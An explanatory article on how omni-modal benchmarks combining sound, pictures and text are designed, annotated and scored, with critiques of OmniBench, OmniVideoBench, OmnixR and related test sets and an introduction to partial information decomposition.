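A test can include both sound and pictures without requiring a model to combine them. Designers can present the same complete question in several modalities and check whether the answer stays the same. They can split the evidence between sound and pictures, so that a model has to connect the two. They can make the sound contradict the picture and check whether the model follows the one the question names. Or they can test each modality separately and add up the scores. The term "omni-modal" covers all four designs, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

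### One question in several modalities

A *consistency test* keeps the content of a question fixed and changes its form. In one *XModBench* question (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a video shows a tennis player hitting the ball several times, and the model has to pick the audio clip with the same number of hits. In another version, the options are written, for example "3 times". Each of the benchmark's 10,220 questions comes in six versions, which cover every pairing of text, vision and sound.

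OmnixR is also a consistency test, although Chen and colleagues set out to test how well models integrate information from several modalities. For the real-world part, they chose only clips whose frames show everything needed to answer. Where a lecturer only told students to solve the problem on the slide, they made the audio version by having a computer voice read out the whole problem. Each version is therefore complete, which makes the comparison between versions fair but also means that a model doesn't have to connect the speech with the slide.

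A model can get the same score on the written and spoken versions of a test without answering the same questions correctly. If it scores 60% on each, it may have answered as few as 20% of the questions correctly in both forms. Testers therefore have to compare the answers question by question to measure consistency.

### Evidence split between modalities

A *joint-reasoning test* uses complementary evidence from different modalities. *OmniVideoBench* (NJU-LINK Team, 2026) gives the example of a question about where a poster hangs in relation to "the person who deployed Culein-Anbar". The poster is visible, but the model can identify the person only from the soundtrack, in which someone in the video mentions having deployed it. The model then has to use the picture to work out where the poster is relative to that person. The correct answer is the back wall, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the left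 wall. Annotators broke the solution to every question into small steps and marked each step as seen or heard. On average a question takes 5.68 steps, and 54% of all steps are visual.

The evidence can also be split three ways. *OMHBench* (Kim, Bang and colleagues, 2025) spreads facts about the same companies, countries or foods over a written text, a chart and a spoken dialogue. The benchmark's questions take three steps, one in each modality. A simplified sample question in the paper needs only the chart and the text. It asks for the inventory of the company whose goodwill, an accounting item, is 8314. The chart gives the goodwill figures and the text gives the inventories. Letters replace the names, so a model can't answer from what it already knows about a company.

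Even within this design, the order of the steps matters. In the half of OMHBench where each step leads to a single item, Gemini 3 Flash answered about 98% of the questions correctly when the first step was in the speech, but about 62% when the last step was. The facts and questions were the same, so a benchmark that used only one order would have misrepresented how well the model combines modalities.

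### Modalities that disagree

A *conflict test* measures whether a model can use the modality that the question asks about and ignore the other. For example, a video shows a barking dog, but the soundtrack is a violin, and the question is "What do you hear?" The right answer is a violin. The question has to specify a modality, because "What is in this clip?" has no single right answer and would only show which modality the model relies on more.

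*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) paired videos with mismatched sound and asked models about either the picture or the sound. Two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2, were roughly 15 to 25% less accurate than on matching clips. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT answered questions about the picture almost as well as before, but their accuracy on the sound fell to between 1% and 4%. The paper concludes that these two models relied almost entirely on vision. A test with matching clips could easily miss this, because a model that sees a dog can correctly report barking without using the audio.

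A model can give a wrong answer in a conflict test because it didn't take in the sound, or because it did and still answered from the picture. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) has examples of both. In 67 of 260 conflicts between an image and a recording, the original model followed the image, while two versions with further training followed the sound. In six printed examples of this pattern, the original model's description of the audio was empty. But in another example, the further-trained versions described a violin melody in the recording and still answered from the image. Asking the model to describe the sound as well as answer the question helps separate the two causes.

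Modality ablation should lower the score on a joint-reasoning test when it removes a needed modality. On a conflict test, removing the misleading modality should raise the score because, as *AVI-Bench* (2026) points out, what remains is an ordinary question about a single modality.

### Separate tests added together

A *breadth test* covers several modalities but doesn't require any question to combine them. One question might ask how many boats appear in a harbour, and another which instrument is playing in the background. This is a reasonable way to test whether one model can do many jobs, but a vision model and an audio model working separately could get full marks. The total score can also hide large differences between modalities. If half the questions are visual and half are about sound, a model that scores 90% on one half and 30% on the other gets the same 60% as a model that scores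 60% on both.

TraceAV-Bench, a set of questions about long videos by Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), is partly a breadth test. Its main score averages twelve tasks, of which seven require sound and picture together, two are mainly visual and three are mainly about sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.3%. Averaging its task results by group gives 66.5% for the joint tasks, 57.5% for the visual ones and 79.7% for sound. The joint-task average is therefore a better measure of joint reasoning than the main score.

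### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory has exact terms for how evidence is spread over two modalities. Suppose a test plays a beep that is either low (0) or high (1) and shows a lamp that is either off (0) or on (1). All four combinations are equally likely, and the question is whether the two bits differ. A model given only the beep or only the lamp will be right 50% of the time, but a model given both can be right every time. Information that is available only from the combination is called *synergistic*.

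Information is *redundant* if either modality supplies it, and *unique* if only one of them does. Changing the rule for the right answer produces each kind:

| The right answer is | Beep alone | Lamp alone | Both | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the bits, which always match | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 bit redundant |
| The value of the beep | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1 bit unique to sound |
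| Whether the bits differ | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1 bit synergistic |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 0.31 bits redundant, 0.5 synergistic |

Under the rule "both bits are 1", a model can gain information without becoming more accurate. Always answering "no" is right 75% of the time without any input. A low beep makes "no" certain, while a high beep leaves the chances even, so a model that hears only the beep still scores 75%. The lamp provides the same kind of partial information. The calculation therefore counts 0.31 bits as redundant, although the beep and the lamp are independent.

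XModBench's tennis question is close to the "differ" rule when the options are recordings, because neither the video alone nor the recordings alone show which recording is correct. So a consistency test can include questions that need two modalities, even though its purpose is to compare versions.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, apply a general method for this, called *partial information decomposition*, to multimodal data. It starts from mutual information, written *I*, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With X₁ and X₂ for the two modalities, Y for the answer, R for redundant information, U₁ and U₂ for unique information and S for synergy:

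I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the method needs one more definition. Liang and colleagues use one that compares the real data, *p*, with imaginary datasets, *q*. Each imaginary dataset keeps the relation between each single modality and the answer, but can pair the two modalities differently. Synergy is the information that depends on the real pairing:

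S = I_p(X₁, X₂; Y) − min_q I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

In the "differ" example, neither the beep alone nor the lamp alone is related to the answer. Both facts also hold in an imaginary dataset where the beep, lamp and answer are all completely random, and there the beep and lamp together give no information about the answer. The minimum is therefore 0, and the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

### What the decomposition can measure on real questions

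For a large collection of examples, the method can estimate which kind of information dominates. Liang and colleagues attributed 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, to synergy between image and question. The figure was 83% for CLEVR, which uses computer-made scenes of simple objects. High synergy makes sense here because the same image can appear with many questions, and the same question with many images. Interpreting a high synergy figure requires knowing which two inputs the researchers compared, because synergy between a picture and a written question is normal in any vision-language benchmark and doesn't show that a model must combine picture and sound.

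Nobody knows the true values for real data, so the team compared its estimates with human ratings. Three people rated 50 examples from each of six datasets, and the kind of information they rated highest matched the estimate for four of the six. The other two datasets were about humour and sarcasm, and the raters often disagreed on whether the words alone were enough.

The two estimation methods identify the kind of interaction more reliably than the amount. On artificial data designed to contain 0.56 bits of synergy and nothing else, they found 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, plus some redundancy. The result also depends on how the data are represented. When Liang and colleagues described the same points by angle and distance instead of horizontal and vertical position, the redundancy disappeared. Models convert pictures and sound into numbers in different ways, so two research teams could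 get different results for the same questions.

Benchmark designers usually want to know whether a particular question needs both modalities. The method is much weaker for this because its quantities describe how inputs and answers vary across many examples. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) calls the measurement for single examples an open issue and proposes an estimator. Zhang and colleagues tested this estimator on 1,000 MMMU questions that people had sorted by whether the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together were enough to answer them. It put 26.5% of the questions in the right category, compared with 24.9% for random choice. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it reached 46.4%. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which also uses the answers that a group of models give with and without each modality, reached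 54.8% on MMMU. That is clearly better but still too low to decide which questions to keep.

The human categories are also open to doubt. One question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map with Wyoming highlighted. Zhang and colleagues' method classifies it as redundant because both the text and the map identify the state. But neither names the capital, so someone who doesn't already know it would fail even with both.

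Researchers can also apply the decomposition to a model's answers instead of the correct ones, to measure what information the model uses. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with three omni-modal models and questions about music videos. They kept the written question fixed and compared only the contributions of video and audio, which avoids the many extra terms of a full three-input decomposition. On questions meant to require both streams, synergy made up only 10 to 13% of the information behind the models' answers, and the largest part was unique to the video.

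Fang and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of the models. It may also be a weakness of the questions, because one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, scored 62% with both streams and still scored 58% without the audio. If the picture is usually enough, a model rarely needs to combine it with the sound. The calculation doesn't settle this, because it counts confident wrong answers as information, just as it does correct ones.

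Different questions about the same clip can give different results. In one example, Fang and colleagues replaced "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" with "Which instrument is being played?", and synergy in the model's later layers fell substantially. People can often name an instrument by sight or sound alone, so a question about a clip with rich sound and pictures doesn't necessarily require reasoning about both.

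For most benchmark designers, the decomposition is more useful as a set of concepts than as a way to measure models. Modality ablation is simpler and partly measures the same thing. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' synergy with how much they depended on the image. The correlation was 0.74 to 0.81 on two general benchmarks, but only 0.40 to 0.46 on two others where knowledge from the text mattered more.

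### The main benchmarks by design

WorldSense (Hong and colleagues, 2025) and Daily-Omni (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) are two widely used joint-reasoning benchmarks. *LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the same design to videos of 10 to 90 minutes. The table classifies each benchmark by what its designers intended, whether or not every question achieves it.

| Benchmark | Where the evidence is | Clip length | Questions | Design |
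|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniBench | Still image and audio | Audio up to 30 s, average 9 s | 1,142 | Joint reasoning |
| OmnixR | Text, image, audio or video, each complete | Varies | 1,400 synthetic, plus questions from 100 real videos | Consistency |
| WorldSense | Video with sound | 15 s to 11 min, average 2.4 min | 3,172 | Joint reasoning |
| Daily-Omni | Video with sound | 30 to 60 s, average 43 s | 1,197 | Joint reasoning |
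| OmniVideoBench | Video with sound | 4 s to 33 min, average 6.4 min | 1,000 | Joint reasoning |
| LVOmniBench | Video with sound | 10 to 91 min, average 34 min | 1,014 | Joint reasoning |
| TraceAV-Bench | Video with sound | 10 to 140 min, average 35 min | 2,200 | Breadth and joint reasoning, with separate tests for false claims |
| OMHBench | Text, chart and speech, no video | Varies | 6,144 | Joint reasoning over three modalities |
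| XModBench | Text, image or silent video, and audio | Varies | 61,320 (10,220 in six versions) | Consistency |

Question counts are best taken from the paper that introduced a benchmark, because comparison tables in later papers contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues swap the counts of OmniBench and AV-Odyssey. Feng and colleagues list 1,500 questions for OmniVideoBench, which is roughly how many remained after the first round of filtering. The final benchmark has 1,000.

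Most of these sets contain less text than the word "omni-modal" suggests. Li and colleagues describe OmniBench as a test of image, audio and text, but the text is only the question and its answer options. Kim and colleagues found the same in WorldSense, Daily-Omni and OmniVideoBench. A model needs to read the text to know what to do, but it doesn't have to find a fact in a document and connect it with something it has seen or heard. Of the joint-reasoning sets in the table, only OMHBench requires a model to do that.

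Audio in these benchmarks is mostly speech. Speech is the relevant sound in 68% of OmniBench's questions and about 75% of those in OmniVideoBench and LVOmniBench, and it is the only kind of sound in OMHBench. A model could get a good overall score by understanding speech, even if it is poor at music. On OmniVideoBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.7% on questions involving speech but only 38.5% on those involving music.

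OmniBench uses still images, so it can't test whether a sound came before or after a movement. Long videos can, but they add the problem of finding the right moment. At Google's rate of 263 tokens per second, an average LVOmniBench video takes about 540,000 tokens. Length affects some models much more than others. On OmniVideoBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 49.4% on clips of up to a minute to 34.9% on those over ten minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%. A low score on long videos may therefore reflect trouble finding or remembering the evidence, even in a model that combines sound and picture well in short clips.

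## Writing questions by hand

Annotators wrote the questions for four of the joint-reasoning benchmarks above: OmniBench, WorldSense, OmniVideoBench and LVOmniBench. They had to write questions that nobody could answer from the picture or the sound alone. This is difficult because people often talk about what is in front of them, so a video's sound and picture tend to give the same information.

### How annotators made OmniBench

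Li and colleagues employed 16 annotators and 5 inspectors, all full-time data workers with higher education. Every question had to depend on both the image and the recording and include at least one confusing wrong option, and the options could not follow a pattern that gave the answer away. Annotators could test their drafts on GPT-4, and had to make sure that leading models could not answer from the image alone.

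Other rules kept the questions varied. The same speaker could appear no more than five times, and annotators could write at most three questions about the same kind of setting.

Annotators also wrote a *rationale* for each answer, stating what the image and the recording each contribute. This makes bad questions easier to spot, because if the note on the recording already contains the answer, the image is unnecessary. The paper includes a question that failed inspection for this reason and went back to the annotators, who had to edit the audio.

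The team gave each question that passed the human inspection to LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open vision-language model, with only the image, with only a transcript of the recording, and with neither. They accepted a question only if LLaVA refused to answer or got it wrong under all three conditions.

Of the 1,142 questions in the final set, 868 (76%) passed without changes, and another 21% needed one or two revisions. The team dropped another 121 questions, just under 10% of the total, because they were too hard to repair.

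The 76% is surprisingly high. If LLaVA had guessed independently under each of the three conditions, only 42% of the questions would have passed at the first attempt, even if every question was perfect. LLaVA must therefore have often refused to answer, or repeated the same wrong answer. A refusal was enough for a question to pass, but it doesn't show that the question was unanswerable.

### Scores on OmniBench

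The first results are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 42.9% when given both image and audio. In 2025, Li and colleagues added Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 56.1%.

Three human testers averaged 63.2%, scoring highest on sound events (75.9%) and lowest on speech (58.7%). Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to time limits, gaps in musical knowledge and the testers not being native speakers. The testers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. If the four options were equally common, two testers chose the same one about 57% of the time. Li and colleagues call this high agreement, but "moderate" would be more accurate. The 63.2% is therefore a poor estimate of what a careful person with enough time could achieve.

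In 2024 many models could not take sound and images together, so Li and colleagues also ran the test with text substitutes. People had written transcripts of the recordings, and a vision-language model wrote captions for the images. These are some of the results with transcripts, in per cent:

| Input | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
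| Image and transcript | 57.6 | 51.1 | 59.4 | 44.4 |
| Transcript only | 45.7 | 47.6 | 33.5 | 22.5 |
| Image only | 42.2 | 31.4 | 43.1 | 26.1 |

Three versions of Unified-IO 2, an open omni-modal model, gained 6.4 points on average when a transcript replaced the recording, but lost 1.9 points when a caption replaced the image. Li and colleagues conclude that such models are weak at processing audio, but add that the machine-written captions may have been worse than the human transcripts.

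A model that does better with a transcript may still have picked up the relevant information from the audio. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that omni-modal models often take in relevant information from sound or pictures but don't use it in their answers. Having a model first describe the input in words, while keeping the original input, improved the results of seven models by about 7%.

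The transcript-only scores also show a weakness in the LLaVA check. Every question in OmniBench passed because LLaVA could not answer it from the transcript, yet GPT-4o scored 45.7% under the same condition, about 21 points above chance. A check with a weak model only shows that that model needed both inputs. GPT-4o may not have fully worked out the answers, since ruling out two of the four options and guessing between the rest gives 50% on average. But such partial shortcuts still raise scores on a benchmark that is supposed to measure whether a model combines sound and picture.

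More recent scores are scarce. Wizwand's *Audio-Visual Reasoning on OmniBench*, a list of published results, ranked Qwen3-Omni first in April 2026 with 63.6%, about the same as the three human testers. The same list gives Qwen2.5-Omni 50 to 51%, while Li and colleagues measured 56.1%, so a five-point gap between two sources may come from the model version or test settings. Some developers now leave OmniBench out of their comparisons. *TLive-Omni* (2026), which introduces a model for understanding live shopping videos, compares it with other models on six general omni-modal benchmarks, but not on OmniBench.

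### A dispute about OmniBench's answers

The most serious criticism of OmniBench comes from *UNO-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that 25% of OmniBench's questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. This team, at the Chinese company Meituan, does not include the Chen and Hu who introduced OmnixR. They checked a random sample of 10 to 20% of the questions in each of several benchmarks. For OmniBench, that is 114 to 228 questions, which gives a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the true figure could be below 20% or above 30%.

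If the 25% error rate is right, a perfect model would score only about 75% on OmniBench. The human testers' 63.2% would mean they got about 84% of the questions whose answer key is correct, which is much more believable for educated adults. If many of the faulty questions are ambiguous, they might also explain some of the disagreement between testers.

But the UNO-Bench paper describes its check in a single sentence, without saying how many people judged each question or how they resolved disagreements. The paper also promotes a competing benchmark, which it rates 100% correct by the same method. Li and colleagues appear not to have published a reply or a corrected answer key. An independent review of a few hundred questions would settle the matter with little effort. Until someone does one, OmniBench scores above about 70% will be hard to interpret.

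In the same check, Chen and Hu's team judged that 90% of the sampled OmniBench questions needed both the image and the recording, as the benchmark's main rule requires. The figure for WorldSense was only 23%. The difference is probably because OmniBench's annotators could choose or edit a recording to complement an image, whereas annotators working with finished videos have to find places where the sound and picture already complement each other.

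### Three benchmarks made from videos

*WorldSense* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the largest team, with 80 professional annotators. The researchers started with about 8,000 videos, mostly from YouTube, and chose the most suitable using automatic measures of movement and of how closely sound and picture are related. Human review left 1,662. Separate reviewers then checked that each question was clear, suitably difficult and impossible to answer from one modality alone, and sent back those that failed.

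Hong and colleagues used models for a second check. They ran Qwen2-VL, which does not accept audio, to test whether questions needed more than the picture. They also used two models that do accept audio, VideoLLaMA2 and OneLLM, to help identify questions that were too easy. But these two scored 25.4% and 22.8% on the finished benchmark, no better than guessing, so their results can't have been a good measure of difficulty. GPT-4o scored 42.6% without any sound, which contradicts the paper's claim that removing either modality makes a question unanswerable.

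*OmniVideoBench* relied more on deletion. Its annotators wrote about 2,500 questions on 628 videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili. The team chose recent videos, to reduce contamination, and limited the number of news reports and documentaries because narrators tend to describe everything on the screen. The questions then went through three rounds of filtering:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to answer with only one modality. The team removed questions that it answered correctly with a plausible explanation, which left about 1,500.
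2. DeepSeek-V3.1, a text-only model, looked for questions that it could answer from general knowledge or from clues in the wording. Annotators deleted or rewrote these, leaving 1,103.
3. A second group of annotators removed questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, which left 1,000, and added the step-by-step solutions.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was a much stronger checker than LLaVA, which is probably one reason the team rejected 60% of its questions while OmniBench rejected only 10%. However, the paper then uses the same model's drop from 41.5% to 31.3% without sound as evidence that the questions need sound. The team had already removed questions that this model could answer from the picture, so a low score without sound was partly guaranteed. Testing a different model of similar strength would have been more informative.

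For LVOmniBench, Tao and colleagues collected more than 3,000 YouTube videos and kept 275. Annotators first wrote more than 1,500 questions, between 1 and 20 for each video, depending on its length and how much happened in it. The team then tested a Gemini model with only the video, only the audio and only the text. Annotators revised or deleted questions that the model could answer from any one of these, leaving 1,014. Even so, the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.2% without sound, compared with 59.0% with it. Sound therefore helps, but many of the questions must still be at least partly answerable from the picture.

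| | OmniBench | WorldSense | OmniVideoBench | LVOmniBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 16, plus 5 inspectors | 80, plus reviewers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Questions before filtering | 1,263 | Not stated | About 2,500 | Over 1,500 |
| Questions kept | 1,142 | 3,172 | 1,000 | 1,014 |
| Model that checked for shortcuts | LLaVA-1.6-34B | Qwen2-VL | Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini |
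| Total length of videos | No videos | 65 hours | 67 hours | At least 140 hours |
| Video per question | No videos | 1.2 minutes | 4 minutes | Over 8 minutes |

The best published scores on all three video sets are below 66%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.8% on OmniVideoBench and 65.8% on LVOmniBench. On WorldSense, Hong and colleagues measured 65.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *TLive-Omni* lists the later Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.5%. The gain is only 0.4 points, although the two papers may have used different settings.

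Only OmniVideoBench has a convincing human score to compare with these. Eight graduate students and two music experts first answered the same 50 questions, and their results differed by no more than five. They then divided the benchmark's questions among themselves, with no time limit, and answered 82.7% correctly. The large gap between this score and OmniBench's 63.2% probably has more to do with the testers, the time limit and the answer key than with the difficulty of the questions.

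### What human annotators add

A person writing questions can use details that a description of the video might leave out. One OmniVideoBench question asks what a young man will do if Steven doesn't stop him. The model has to work out from the soundtrack who Steven is and that he is interrupting. The ring box and the young man's serious expression, both visible in the video, point to the right answer, which is that he wants to surprise his girlfriend. Someone also mentions cookies, and all three wrong options are about cookies. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose one of them. A program writing questions from a summary of this scene could easily miss the ring box.

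Good wrong options take particular care. OmniVideoBench's annotators had to write options of similar length and tone, and take the wrong ones from things that appear in the video. They also had to keep the options equally different from each other. The paper defines the distance between two options as the number of units of meaning that occur in one but not in both:

d(oᵢ, oⱼ) = |Sᵢ △ Sⱼ|

Here Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the sets of units in the two options, and △ selects the units that the sets don't share. Suppose the right answer is "a man in a red coat" and the wrong options include "a man in a blue coat" and "a woman in a red coat". The distance from the right answer to each of these wrong options is 2, but the distance between the two wrong options is 4. A model could find the right answer without watching the video by picking the option that most resembles the others. It would not have this clue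 if the options were four men in coats of different colours.

These rules seem to have worked, since the options apparently gave Gemini 2.0 Flash little help beyond the chance to guess. Its score fell from 41.5% to 27.1% when the team removed the options and asked for free answers. The paper presents this drop as a sign that multiple choice overstates ability, but lucky guesses are enough to explain all of it. A model that knows 22% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 41.5% on average.

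Annotators who listen to the original sound can also ask about things a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice. Tao and colleagues tested how much this matters on LVOmniBench's speech questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.5% with silent video, 54.2% with an automatic transcript added and 60.7% with the original audio. The 6.5-point difference between transcript and audio may come partly from tone and partly from hearing who is speaking and when. Qwen3-Omni did better with the transcript than with the audio, so a question about tone of voice is only useful for comparing models that can detect it.

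People can also judge how hard a question is. Tao and colleagues rated each question as low, medium or high difficulty, based on how much of the video it covers and how complex the reasoning is. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.3%, 68.1% and 45.0% on the three levels. Sorting by video length or question type might not have produced such a clear order.

OmniVideoBench makes a stronger claim, that a model can't write questions harder than its own abilities allow. This is plausible when the model has to watch a video and work out the answers itself. It doesn't apply when a program builds questions from facts it already has, as in OMHBench, because the right answer is then known however hard the question is for a model.

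### The costs

None of the four papers states the cost of annotation when describing its procedure, but the length of the videos sets a minimum for the time required. One person would need about three and a half working weeks to watch LVOmniBench's videos once. Writing the questions, checking them and searching through the rejected videos would take much longer.

Writing questions by hand is expensive, so the sets are small. OmniVideoBench has only 91 questions about music, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash on these questions by 52.8% to 49.5%, a difference of three answers. Anyone who mainly wants to compare models on music needs a larger or more specialized set.

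Annotators also have habits that create shortcuts. Tao and colleagues found that some of their annotators relied too much on timestamps and explicit descriptions. If a question is about what someone says at a particular minute of a half-hour video, the model doesn't have to search the whole video, which removes much of the difficulty that LVOmniBench is meant to test. The guidelines had warned against this, but the team still had to rewrite or discard questions at the end, so it would be sensible to inspect each annotator's first few questions before they write hundreds more.

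Replacing questions is also slow. Once OmniVideoBench's videos are too old to protect against contamination, a team that wants new material has to repeat most of the work.

Chen and colleagues made most of the material for UNO-Bench themselves to avoid contamination and repetitive videos. They collected new photographs and videos, and more than 20 people recorded the dialogue, some of it in Sichuan dialect. This makes it easier to split the evidence between sound and picture, and by the team's count 98% of the questions need both. But recordings scripted for a test are less natural than those made for another purpose. Some shortcuts also remained. Although the team had checked the questions with models and then by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.3% from the audio alone, 15 points above chance.

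## Putting the same question into different modalities

Writing questions by hand is slow, so some researchers convert existing questions into other modalities. OmnixR has two sets of converted questions, one made by a program and the other by people. Each version of a question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that understands all modalities equally well should get the same score in every modality.

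### How the program converts a question

The synthetic set has 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 from each of its 14 subjects. For the image version, a program writes each question in black on a white background. The font lacked many mathematical symbols, so the program replaces them with codes from the typesetting language LaTeX, such as "\Sigma" for Σ. If these codes appear in the finished image, it is slightly harder to read than the original text. The team considered using image generators instead, but could not ensure that a generated picture would contain all the information.

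To make the audio version, Gemini 1.5 Pro first rewrites equations in words, because Google's text-to-speech software had trouble with them. For example, "x² − 5x − 4 ≤ 10" becomes "x squared minus five x minus four less than or equal to ten". The recordings last 32 seconds on average. Rewriting the equations can introduce ambiguity and may cause a wrong answer, since "one over x plus two" could mean 1/x + 2 or 1/(x + 2).

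The video version shows one word at a time, for one second each. The average video has 117 frames, or about 30,000 tokens at Google's current token rates. The written question takes fewer than 200. The longest video has 552 frames, but GPT-4o accepted only 250, so the testers dropped the rest. The answer options come at the end of each question, so GPT-4o probably never received some of them.

The program can also split a question, with the main part as an image or video and the options as speech.

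### A hundred questions from real lessons

For the real set, two annotators each spent about 30 hours watching 100 educational YouTube videos to find questions that require serious reasoning. The team chose 100 clips about mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding, which works out to about 36 minutes of viewing per question kept. Clips could not include the answer, and some deliberately contain irrelevant or misleading frames.

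Chen and colleagues report that the annotators then made the other versions by hand. For the image, they took the frame that shows the question, or merged two or three frames. Five people transcribed the text, with help from tools such as Gemini, and turned open questions into multiple choice. Some of the audio versions use a computer-generated voice, so even the real set is partly synthetic.

### The 2024 results

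The testers gave each model a written instruction to think step by step. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the synthetic set, then on the real set, in per cent.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 / 86 | 57.3 / 78 | 56.6 / 71 | 36.3 / 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.9 / 80 | 36.3 / 65 | 53.9 / 64 | 15.1 / 53 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 / 85 | 60.1 / 79 | – | 53.1 / 73 |
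| GPT-4o mini | 72.6 / 75 | 48.5 / 63 | – | 18.6 / 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.7 / 78 | 26.9 / 41 | – | – |
| Qwen 72B | 70.1 / 79 | 63.5 / 52 | – | 11.0 / 27 |

Every model did best on text. These models are long out of date, but the results still show what can cause such gaps.

One cause is misreading. A sample question asks for 4¾% of $24.85, which is $1.18. GPT-4o answered correctly from the text, but it misread the percentage in the other two versions, calculating 4/3 of the amount from the video and 3/4 of it from the image. Its arithmetic was correct both times, but neither result was among the options.

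Another cause is the layout. The original images run the ten options together in continuous text. Listing them separately raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 57.3% to 64.6%. Showing eight words per video frame instead of one raised its video score from 36.3% to 47.9%, which closes more than half of the gap with the original images. The size of a modality gap therefore depends partly on how the question is presented.

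Some models also wrote out their reasoning less often for videos than for text. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for 89% of the text questions but only 23% of the videos. This can't fully explain the lower video scores, because GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning for 99% of the videos and still scored 18 points lower than on text.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores on split questions to the difficulty of combining modalities. Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble reading the images and videos, but its scores show no sign that combining them with speech made things worse. With the question as video and the options as speech, it scored 40.1%, compared with 36.3% when the video contained everything, so moving the options into speech helped. With the question as an image and the options as speech, it scored 61.8%, compared with 57.3% for images alone and 56.6% for audio alone.

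On GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99.1% on text, 92.5% on images, 86.8% on audio and 80.3% on video. The team published these results despite suspecting contamination. The drops are smaller than on MMLU-Pro, which fits that suspicion, but this is only weak evidence because GSM8K is also easier and has no list of ten options to read.

### Extract-then-answer prompting

*Extract-then-answer prompting* splits the task into two requests. The tester first asks the model only to extract the text from the image, recording or video. The tester then gives the model its own transcript, without the original, and asks it to answer the question.

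Extracting the text before answering suits the synthetic set because its questions were originally text. An accurate transcript restores the original question and lets the model work in text, its best modality. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 56.6% to 69.9% on audio and from 36.3% to 48.6% on video. GPT-4o was an exception, falling from 53.1% to 25.0% on video. The GPT models replied that they could not extract the text for nearly half of the questions. Chen and colleagues report extract-then-answer scores alongside the ordinary ones so that nobody can gain an unnoticed advantage from the technique.

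Their main results exaggerate its benefit on images. For the Gemini and Claude models, the ordinary scores come from the original layout, but the extract-then-answer scores match those for the clearer layout in a separate comparison. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 still has this mismatch. Here are the gains in percentage points, first as the main results imply them and then with the layout held fixed:

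| Model | Main results | Original layout | Clearer layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.2 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.8 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.7 | 9.5 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29.3 | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.3 | 15.0 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

The technique helped every model in both layouts, so the basic finding stands. But for Claude 3 Opus on the original layout, the true gain is about a quarter of the apparent one. The clearer layout made Opus's transcripts more useful by reducing transcription errors from 19% of characters to 5%.

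On the real set, extract-then-answer prompting lowered the audio scores from 71% to 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 64% to 51% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 100 questions, these drops are close to the margin of error, but both models' scores fell, so the effect is probably real. Chen and colleagues suspect that the noise and redundancy of natural recordings caused it. A transcript of a lesson contains everything the teacher said, and the model has to find the question in it. The testers' limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may also have lowered the scores. That is enough to transcribe about five minutes of speech, while the longest recording lasts 22 minutes. Longer transcripts would have been cut off, perhaps before the question.

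The paper's conclusion that models can no longer rely on the technique with real material is true for audio but too general. The technique raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 53% to 73% on the real videos and Claude 3 Opus's from 41% to 63% on the real images.

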